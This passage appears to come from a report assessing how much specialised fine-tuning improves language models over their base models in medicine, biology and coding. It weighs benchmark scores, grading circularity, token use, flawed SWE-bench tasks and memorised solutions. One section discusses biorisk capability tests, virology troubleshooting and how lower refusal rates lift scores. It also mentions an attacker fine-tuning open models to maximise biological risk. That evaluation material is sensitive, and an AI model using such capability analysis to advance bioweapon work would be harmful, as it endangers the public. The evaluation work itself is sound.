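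The four medical models that gained on these tests each used four to nine times as much computing time as the general model they were compared with. Baichuan-M3 used less than its base model and scored slightly lower. Warner and colleagues didn't tune the software for every model, so computing time is only a rough guide to how much text each one wrote. Still, differences this large suggest that the four medical models worked through the questions at greater length.

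More reasoning can raise a general model's win rate about as much as medical fine-tuning does. Warner and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at several reasoning-effort settings. Moving from low to high effort raised the larger model's win rate from 0.552 to 0.587 and the smaller one's from 0.482 to 0.536. These rises of 0.034 and 0.054 are close to the gaps of 0.035 to 0.057 between the medical models and their general counterparts. This doesn't prove that longer answers caused the medical models' gains, because Gemma 3 was trained differently from gpt-oss and might not benefit as much from extra reasoning.

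The MedGemma comparison has another weakness. Warner and colleagues followed each developer's recommended settings, so they ran Gemma 3 at a temperature of 1.0 and MedGemma at zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Randomness can lower a model's score when a question has only one right answer, so some of MedGemma's advantage may come from the settings.

Baichuan-M3 looks better on open-ended tasks, where other language models grade the answers. Its win rate there was 0.568, against 0.516 for its base. The comparison included only 12 models, so the difference amounts to beating one more model on slightly more than half of the tasks. Similarly, Baichuan-M2 narrowly lost to Qwen3 30B-A3B, the newer general model, on the checkable tests but led it by 0.476 to 0.413 on the open-ended ones.

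Baichuan had trained M2 to satisfy detailed scoring sheets, so its lead on tests with similar grading is unsurprising. Some of that lead may come from better answering habits rather than more medical knowledge, as with Vitabile and colleagues' small models.

Warner and colleagues suspect that medical training damaged Baichuan-M3's ability to use tools. They gave some models a calculator for a test of medical arithmetic and looked at the questions where each model did worse with it than without it. Baichuan-M3 had 77 of these, and on 96.1% of them it never used the calculator. The explanation isn't certain, because Qwen3 Next, a general model, also didn't use it on most of the questions where it did worse.

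Jeong and colleagues and Warner and colleagues can probably both be right. On a test of a few hundred questions, a difference of one or two points is usually not statistically significant, but it can move a model past several rivals in a ranking. Jeong and colleagues also searched for the best prompt for each model, while Warner and colleagues used a standard prompt for each test. A standard prompt leaves more room for training to improve the way a model answers.

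The methods of medical training had also changed. Jeong and colleagues mostly examined models whose developers had added PubMed text or question sets to somebody else's model. Google adapted its own Gemma, with full knowledge of the original training, and Baichuan used reinforcement learning with a large grading system. These methods may well add more than PubMed text. A customer of a fine-tuning service is in a weaker position than Google, because they don't know what the base model has already learned and can't freely choose the training method.

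Warner and colleagues expect that adapting the best general models would raise medical performance further, but their own results offer only mixed support. Baichuan-M3, which had the strongest base model of the group, improved over that base on open-ended tasks but not on those with checkable answers. One comparison is far too little to show that strong base models can't benefit from fine-tuning, but the gains on smaller models don't show that the same training would help a frontier model.

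### Medical products against general chatbots

None of the medical models led either ranking. Baichuan-M3 came eighth on the checkable tests, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 0.663. Across the 11 open-ended tests it came third, behind GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624), although Baichuan claims to have beaten GPT-5.2 on one test, HealthBench.

Even among open-weight models, a newer general model could beat a much larger, older medical one. When Jeong and colleagues were writing, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights ranked above Meditron, a medical adaptation of Llama 2 with 70 billion, on a public medical leaderboard. A team would have scored higher there by waiting for Llama 3 than by adapting Llama 2.

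OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial assistants that use medical literature to answer clinicians' questions. The preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested both against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench. The general models scored higher, with GPT-5 scoring highest, and the clinical tools did worse on completeness, communication and awareness of context.

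*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. These models outperformed the clinical tools on all three tests, according to Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* presented the result as a challenge to the value of specialised tools.

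According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was grading the answers, and that another OpenAI model was among the winners. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduces the influence of any one company, but the three graders are also the three general models being tested, and the reviewer pointed out that some circularity remained.

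The more convincing addition was a test with human judges, which used 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to a secure version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, while OpenEvidence got 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, though the systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

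The questions may have favoured the general models somewhat, since they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a chatbot. Someone looking up a drug dose in a reference tool might ask differently. The first reviewer also objected that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' web pages but reached the general models through a programming interface. A web page can add hidden instructions or shorten an answer. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools offer no such interface. That is a good reason for the choice, but the difference could still have affected the results.

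The same physicians gave Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, a score of 3.27. It isn't a specialised medical product but scored about the same as the two that are, which makes medical specialisation a less likely explanation for their lower scores. All three products build their answers around retrieved documents, and physicians may have preferred the fuller answers of a chatbot. OpenEvidence did particularly badly on clarity, averaging 2.84.

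Spichak (2026), a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, quotes UpToDate's complaint that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because the researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. But it doesn't explain why twelve physicians who couldn't see the systems' names all preferred the same group of systems. Spichak also notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

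The main objection to using the physicians' scores to estimate what fine-tuning adds is that the companies don't disclose how they trained the models behind these products, so outsiders can't subtract a base model's score. The scores fit two explanations. OpenEvidence may have gained a great deal from medical training and still trail GPT-5.2 because it started from a much weaker model. Or its medical training may have added nothing, and its performance may come mostly from its search system.

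Another reviewer pointed out that a specialised medical model very narrowly beat the best mass-market model on NOHARM, a test of clinical safety described in a 2025 preprint by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues. So general models don't win every medical comparison, but a specialised model's lead over the best general model is no better a measure of how much medical training added than a deficit is.

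## How much has fine-tuning added in biology?

OpenAI has published a comparison between a biology model and the model it was trained from. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison for the clinical assistants. OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and laboratory research, in April 2026, a second version in June and a third in October. The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, gives the clearest measure of what fine-tuning added, because OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 on extra life-science data and ran both models on the same tests.

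The April results are weaker evidence, since OpenAI didn't name the base model. In BixBench, a model gets data files from biological research and answers questions by writing and running its own analysis. The Decoder reports a 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4, which is only about five questions because the test has just a few hundred.

LABBench2 has eleven kinds of research task, such as finding information in papers, querying databases, editing DNA sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of them. OpenAI says the most notable improvement was on CloningQA, in which the model has to design all the DNA and enzymes needed to clone a piece of DNA. This is closer to real laboratory work than answering exam questions.

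OpenAI also tested the April model on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked around the 84th percentile of human experts at designing new sequences. But OpenAI compared the model only with 57 past scores from those experts, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from the biology training.

### What biology training added to GPT-5.5

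OpenAI designed all four tests it used to show what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is good for. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes the tests, and the system card gives the scores and the average number of tokens per answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 → GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Remaining errors removed | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | read chemical structures, predict a drug's properties, plan its synthesis | 25.1 → 27.5 | 3% | −7% |
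| GeneBench | plan and carry out a long analysis of genetic data | 20.4 → 21.6 | 2% | −31% |
| LifeSciBench | do tasks from working researchers, from weighing evidence to planning studies | 58.8 → 63.4 | 11% | +3% |
| Labwork Bench | predict how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 55.8 → 63.2 | 17% | −5% |

The training helped with laboratory procedures and general research tasks, but hardly at all with genetics or medicinal chemistry. GPT-5.5 failed at least three quarters of the time in those two fields, so saturation can't explain the small gains. OpenAI's card has no confidence intervals. A later version of MedChemBench contains 99 problems, and if the June version was about the same size, a gain of 2.4 points means two or three more problems solved.

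In OpenAI's *Rosalind*, a product page, the company claims much larger improvements by dividing each score by the number of tokens. On GeneBench it advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". The page doesn't name the model used for comparison, but the June figures give exactly this number:

$$\frac{21.6}{20.4}\times\frac{24{,}270}{16{,}721}\approx 1.537.$$

The first fraction is the improvement in the score, about 6%, and the second is the saving in tokens. Nearly all of the advertised gain therefore comes from using fewer tokens. This would be of some use even to someone with bad intentions, who could make about 45% more attempts with the same number of tokens. But it doesn't mean that the model can solve many problems that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

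OpenAI's control over the tests is a more serious problem for LifeSciBench and Labwork Bench, where the gains are larger. OpenAI says it uses LifeSciBench to guide GPT-Rosalind's development, which may have steered the training towards that kind of task. Outside experts judge LifeSciBench, which improves the grading but doesn't remove any advantage GPT-Rosalind gained this way.

LifeSciBench also leaves the gap between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the best general model uncertain. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the ranking did not include Anthropic's Claude models, as Buntz (2026) points out in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*.

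### Better at laboratory problems, no better at virology

OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI says it trained the model for beneficial research and not specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, so these tests show how far the gains spread beyond the intended work. The table includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which thezvi describes in *GPT 5.5* as the same underlying model with far more computing power (roughly ten times as much, according to OpenAI).

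| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished laboratory procedures) | 44.1 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | 37.3 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7 | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| Choosing proteins that bind to a target | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Designing DNA that binds to a given protein | 13.8 | 13.6 | 16.5 |

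The biology model scored lower than GPT-5.5 on virology, ProtocolQA and DNA design, although OpenAI writes that it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. The gaps on ProtocolQA and DNA design were each less than a point. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, that is a difference of about one question.

TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA look very similar, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained 9.2 points on one and nothing on the other. For ProtocolQA, the question writers put a glaring error into a well-known published procedure, described the failed result and asked how to fix it. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. They had to substantially change several steps in any procedure that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, with subtler mistakes such as a poor way of mixing a sample.

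One explanation is that OpenAI's new training data taught the model the practical details that scientists rarely publish. That would fit the good result on Labwork Bench, which also uses private laboratory data. But with only 156 questions, chance alone could easily produce a 9-point difference if the two models made their errors independently. OpenAI published only the totals, so outsiders can't make the more precise question-by-question comparison.

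The virology result is also uncertain, because a fall of 2.5 points on a test of a few hundred questions could be chance. It's safer to conclude that the training made little difference than that it did harm. Still, a model can become better at laboratory work in general without improving much at troubleshooting virology experiments, even though many of the techniques are the same.

Given this narrow transfer, a company that trains a model on ordinary drug research probably won't make it much better at virology without noticing. The finding is much less reassuring about a customer who deliberately trains a model on virology. OpenAI didn't try that with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, although Wallace and colleagues did try to maximise biological risk with the much weaker gpt-oss.

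Comparing the biology-trained model with GPT-5.5 Pro helps to separate what training added from what GPT-5.5 could already do with more computation. On biorisk knowledge, extra computation raised the score by 3.4 points and biology training by 2.8, so a user could have got the same benefit without fine-tuning. On virology, extra computation helped slightly and training didn't. Training helped more than computation only on TroubleshootingBench, where it added 9.2 points compared with 5.5. If that difference is real, a company that used extra computation to estimate its model's maximum ability would have underestimated it.

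### How much of the gain is fewer refusals?

Some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain may come from being trained not to refuse advanced biology questions. The third version shows how large this effect can be.

OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model. OpenAI added no biology training and changed only which questions the model will answer and who may use it. The difference in what the two models will answer must therefore come from outside the weights, such as from instructions or filters.

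On the biorisk knowledge questions, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while the specialised GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 15 points higher because it refused fewer questions, not because fine-tuning had added knowledge.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused even fewer of the questions, 1.8%. OpenAI's June card doesn't give a refusal rate for GPT-5.5, so we can only estimate how much refusals affected the comparison. Under the same assumptions as in the Labwork Bench example, they would explain the whole gain of 2.8 points if GPT-5.5 refused about 5% of the biorisk questions. To explain the whole gain on TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about 17% of the questions and the biology model none. That seems high for questions about failed laboratory procedures, but GPT-6 Astra's refusals on the biorisk questions show that it is possible.

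To correct for this when it judges danger, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. That gives GPT-Rosalind-6 a score of 85.0% on the biorisk questions, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. The score probably overstates what the model knows, since it would get some of the questions it refused wrong, but a safety decision should err in that direction.

### Could tools do the same job?

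Access to the web can change a biology score by as much as some of GPT-Rosalind's gains. In October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test run by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. That 2.4-point difference equals GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain on MedChemBench and is larger than the April model's 1.9-point lead on BixBench. A tool won't help equally on every test, but even a small advantage of this kind could produce a lead the size of the one on BixBench.

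OpenAI offers a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, with written procedures for common tasks. Anyone can use it with a general model. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Buntz that GPT-Rosalind brings deeper knowledge of the field when it uses the plugins. That may well be true, but OpenAI's launch posts don't report a BixBench score for GPT-5.4 with the plugin, so we can't tell whether the April lead required any fine-tuning.

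### A better general model added more than biology training

GPT-Rosalind-6 scored about 17 to 21 percentage points higher than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on OpenAI's research tests, although only the older model had received separate biology training. Infobae reports that scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genetics, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from working scientists. In June, biology training had added 1 to 5 points in the same three areas.

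The figures can't be compared exactly. In June, OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the scientists' tasks, almost 20 points more than in October, so the tasks, the grading or the settings must have changed. OpenAI also used the largest reasoning budget it had tried and ran the genetics test with a different setup from the one customers get. But both models in the October comparison took the newer tests, and the general model scored much higher.

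Biology data may still have been useful. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on the material from GPT-Rosalind-5.5, along with much more of the same kind. In that case specialist training would still matter, but as part of making a general model. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

The newer MedChemBench shows a similar jump between general models. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared with the 27.5% that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored in June, because the newer version gives partial credit for close predictions. The problems also come from published papers and patents, so some of the answers may have been in the models' pretraining data. GPT-6 Astra was best at working out molecular structures and explaining evidence, and weaker at choosing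 compounds and predicting their numerical properties.

### Training on cells and proteins

The gain can be much larger when the fine-tuning data is of a kind that the base model was hardly trained on. General language models are trained on a great deal of text about genes but very few raw measurements from cells. Researchers at Yale and Google fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 2 on such measurements to make C2S-Scale. They turned each cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active, and trained the model on more than 50 million cells. C2S-Scale could predict how a drug would change a cell's gene activity, a task that training on ordinary text does very little to prepare a model for.

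In 2025, researchers used C2S-Scale, a fine-tuned version of Gemma, to look for drugs that would make tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked out silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model was useful. It doesn't give a gain in points, because one successful prediction can't show how often the model is right or how often unmodified Gemma would have been.

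OpenAI similarly made GPT-4b micro by further training a small version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. Together with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, it used the model to redesign two of the proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. In 2025 the two companies reported that the new versions raised markers of this change more than fifty-fold compared with the natural proteins. This comparison doesn't show how much the further training added. To measure that, the companies would also have had to make and test proteins designed by the base model.

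GPT-Rosalind-5.5's protein result shows why large ratios can mislead. In one of the risk tests, the model had four attempts to identify which of five very similar proteins binds to a target. The biology model succeeded 3.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%, so the biology model's odds of success were about eight times higher. But picking one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time on a single attempt. The models weren't told that exactly one protein was correct, so their answers may often have included several proteins or none. Some of the improvement may come from a change in how many proteins the answers included. Both scores are also far below the 50% at which OpenAI would start to worry.

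General models have since become much better at designing proteins, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In computer tests, OpenAI's latest models designed small proteins to fit a target, predicted how molecules interact and ranked the effects of changes to a protein. They matched or beat specialised protein models on most tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. A researcher could change the task by changing the prompt.

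OpenAI's general models were still clearly weaker than the specialised models at predicting a protein's complete structure. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, but specialised models had helped supply the sequences and choose which to test.

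## How much has fine-tuning added in programming?

In programming, general models have already taken over much of the work of specialised ones. OpenAI has twice offered separate coding models and later replaced them with general models. Programming also has some of the largest published gains over a base model, partly because code can be checked automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier than in medicine or biology.

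### Learning to write short programs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's general GPT models on Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They called the result Codex. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises.

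Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs it on a set of unit tests, which check that the function gives the right outputs. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt passes every test. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Chen and colleagues generated $n=200$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

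$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random are all wrong. If only 2 of the 200 answers to a problem are correct, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@100 is about 75%. Pass@100 better measures what someone can achieve if they can test each attempt and discard the failures.

A GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of the HumanEval programming problems on a single attempt, while Codex, at the same size, solved 28.8%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. Smaller GPT models stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, so Codex's gain wasn't just from answering more reliably. Further training on short, correct functions like those in HumanEval raised Codex's single-attempt score to 37.7%.

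Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens, far more than most customers of a fine-tuning service would have. At the rate reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, this much training would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, well within the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. Chen and colleagues were surprised that starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but didn't improve the result, which they thought might be because they had so much code. Codex was therefore close to a new model built from code, and its gain is a poor guide to what a few thousand examples could add.

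By 2023, general models had already learned some programming in pretraining. *Code Llama* (2023), the paper in which Meta introduced its coding version of Llama 2, says that code from public software had become a standard part of their training text. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that Llama 2 with 13 billion weights solved 20.1% of problems in one attempt (pass@1), while the Python version of Code Llama at the same size solved 43.3%. That gain of 23 points removed 29% of Llama 2's errors. With 100 attempts per problem, the two models scored 61.2% and 94.1%.

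Code Llama was still about 24 points behind GPT-4 on HumanEval, where OpenAI had reported 67%. The survey also lists 82% for GPT-4 from another source, so differences in testing could change a score by 15 points. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports Meta's finding that, for the same budget, training Llama 2, a general model, further on code worked better than training a model on code alone.

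### Repairing real software

HumanEval soon became too easy. The survey already listed a system built around GPT-4 that scored 94.4%. HumanEval also tests only short functions, which are a small part of a programmer's work. Researchers turned to SWE-bench, a 2023 test made from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. In one of these problems, the login code of Django, a web framework, queried the database even when nobody had entered a username.

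OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. The model gets the original report of the problem and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It has to find where the code needs changing and change it. The new code must then pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes if the repair works, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

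Most systems attempt these tasks as agents, meaning the model repeatedly opens files, runs commands and reads the results before deciding what to do next. Training an agent requires many broken projects that a computer can run and test. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 such tasks from real projects. Training on them raised scores by up to 19 points. Their best system reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but it also used a second model trained to judge the agent's attempts.

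*SWE-smith* (2025) collected far more tasks, 50,000 from 128 projects, by using software to alter working code. It trained a model with 32 billion weights on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, and the model scored 40.2%.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a much larger gain from a large collection of real tasks. Training on these tasks raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small general model, from 22.0% to 64.0%, which removed 54% of its errors and multiplied its odds of success by 6.3. The model was still about 17 points behind the best score of the time, 80.9%. The researchers also trained models on the two older collections for comparison. SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, although it has about 20 times as many tasks. They concluded that models learn more from real problems than from artificial ones.

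This is one of the largest gains in any field, but part of it may come from eliciting programming ability the model already had. A small model with little practice as an agent may fail for reasons other than weak programming, such as losing track of the files it has read or stopping before it has tested its fix.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, a programming software company, built its Composer 2 model on a much stronger base, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model with about a trillion weights. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining the model on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in an environment that closely copied Cursor's own product. It rewarded the model mainly for correct code, but also for good style and for finishing easy tasks quickly.

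The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and with GPT-5.4, a leading general model at the time. Kimi's developers had published their own scores for two of the tests.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developers' figure | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
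| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that isn't limited to Python, Composer 2 scored either 8.6 or 0.7 points higher than Kimi, depending on which score for Kimi is right. Kimi's two scores probably differ because of the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Cursor had trained Composer 2 to work with Cursor's tools, while Kimi had to use them without that training. The Cursor Research Team describe the two models' performance on this test as similar.

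The gain of 25.3 points on CursorBench is much larger, but Cursor made both the test and the training environment. CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's own engineers, with short, vague instructions and a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests. The tasks are more realistic, and models can't have learned the answers from the web because the tasks are private. But a model trained to suit Cursor's tools and style has an advantage on them. The Terminal-Bench result is the most convincing, because Cursor didn't write that test and Composer 2 scored 10.9 points above even the higher score for Kimi.

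Cursor's training run raised both the model's average score and the share of tasks that it solved at least once in several attempts. The team concluded that the model had learned to solve new problems. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, but that should raise only the average score. The rise in both measures is therefore evidence of added ability, though the base model might have found the same solutions if given more attempts.

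Cursor also found that a model already specialised in code can benefit from more training on code. Cursor gave a small coding model, Qwen3-Coder, three amounts of continued pretraining and then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also received higher rewards.

### OpenAI's coding models join the general line

One of OpenAI's first Codex models, code-davinci-002, became the foundation of its general model GPT-3.5, according to *From Codex to GPT-5.4* (Vaughan, 2026), a history on a personal blog. OpenAI closed the original Codex service in 2023 and brought the name back in May 2025 for a coding model made from its reasoning model o3. It now also uses the name for its programming software, which can run different models.

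OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding", with training on large engineering tasks such as building whole projects and reviewing code. In December, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) described GPT-5.2-Codex similarly, as a version of GPT-5.2. The table's first two rows use scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*, and the other rows use scores from *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026).

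| General model → coding version | Test | Score | Remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5-Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 → 74.5 | 6% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5-Codex | OpenAI's refactoring test | 33.9 → 51.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6 → 56.4 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2 → 64.0 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Lancer | 74.6 → 76.0 | 6% |

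The gains on the public tests were tiny, and a change in how the models were tested could easily produce gains of that size. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it counted only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the rest didn't run on its systems. The usual figure for GPT-5 is 74.9%, which probably comes from those 477 tasks. Compared with that figure, GPT-5-Codex would seem slightly worse than the model it came from.

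GPT-5-Codex scored 17.4 points higher than GPT-5 on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. One of OpenAI's example refactoring tasks changes 232 files. On the lightest tenth of requests from OpenAI employees, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, but on the heaviest tenth it worked for twice as long. Some of its gain on large tasks may therefore come from working longer.

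GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, between the two models in the table. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that it scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the older model was also a coding specialist and OpenAI ran the newer one at a higher reasoning effort.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was already a partial merger of coding and general models. OpenAI said it combined the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The new model led GPT-5.2 by only 1.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but by 6.8 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and by 15.1 on Terminal-Bench, which includes work such as compiling code and setting up servers. These figures compare it with OpenAI's best general model at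 the time. They don't measure its gains over a base model, because OpenAI published no scores for a version of GPT-5.3 without the coding specialisation.

OpenAI completed the merger in March 2026 with GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes it as the company's first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. The general model scored 0.9 points higher than the specialist on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a computer-use test from 64.7% to 74.0%, because a new setting let the model see images at their original resolution. This 9.3-point gain required no training, yet it was larger than any of GPT-5.2-Codex's gains in the table.

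OpenAI has kept to a single line of models since then. Romain Huet of OpenAI said there had been no separate Codex model since GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. By August 2026, OpenAI's developer guide, *Models*, recommended the general GPT-5.6 Sol for complex reasoning and coding. In November, OpenAI added two general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to the Codex software. But specialised coding models still exist elsewhere. Microsoft presented its own that same week, according to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026).

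### Faults in the tests

OpenAI found serious faults in two of the benchmarks behind these comparisons. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required details that the model couldn't have known. In one case, a correct repair would fail unless the model named a new function `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description.

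About 82 of the test's 500 problems (16%) are flawed, but models could pass some of them if they had memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the release notes of a later version of Django.

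GPT-5-Codex's 1.7-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to eight or nine problems. With this many faulty tests and memorised answers, such a small gain is almost no evidence of how much OpenAI's coding training added. The same faults can't explain most of the 42-point gain in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. Even if all 82 flawed problems had changed from failures to successes for reasons other than better programming, they would account for only 16 points.

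Contamination could affect that larger gain in another way. OpenAI didn't test Qwen models, so the solutions may or may not have been in their pretraining data. If the small Qwen model had memorised some of them, the fine-tuned version could make more use of them than the original because it works better as an agent. The gain would then look larger than on unfamiliar software. The same applies to the earlier results from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith.

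In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark covers four programming languages. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249.

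Some broken tasks reject good repairs, while others have such weak tests that incomplete repairs can pass. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole test. GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about six tasks and GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is about seven, so both are weak evidence of which model is better at programming.

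The audits didn't cover Terminal-Bench, SWE-Lancer, CursorBench or SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-bench Multilingual also takes its tasks from the history of public software, so it may have some of the same faults. HumanEval's short, handwritten problems avoid most of those faults, and the early gains of 20 to 30 points are too large for a few bad tests to explain.

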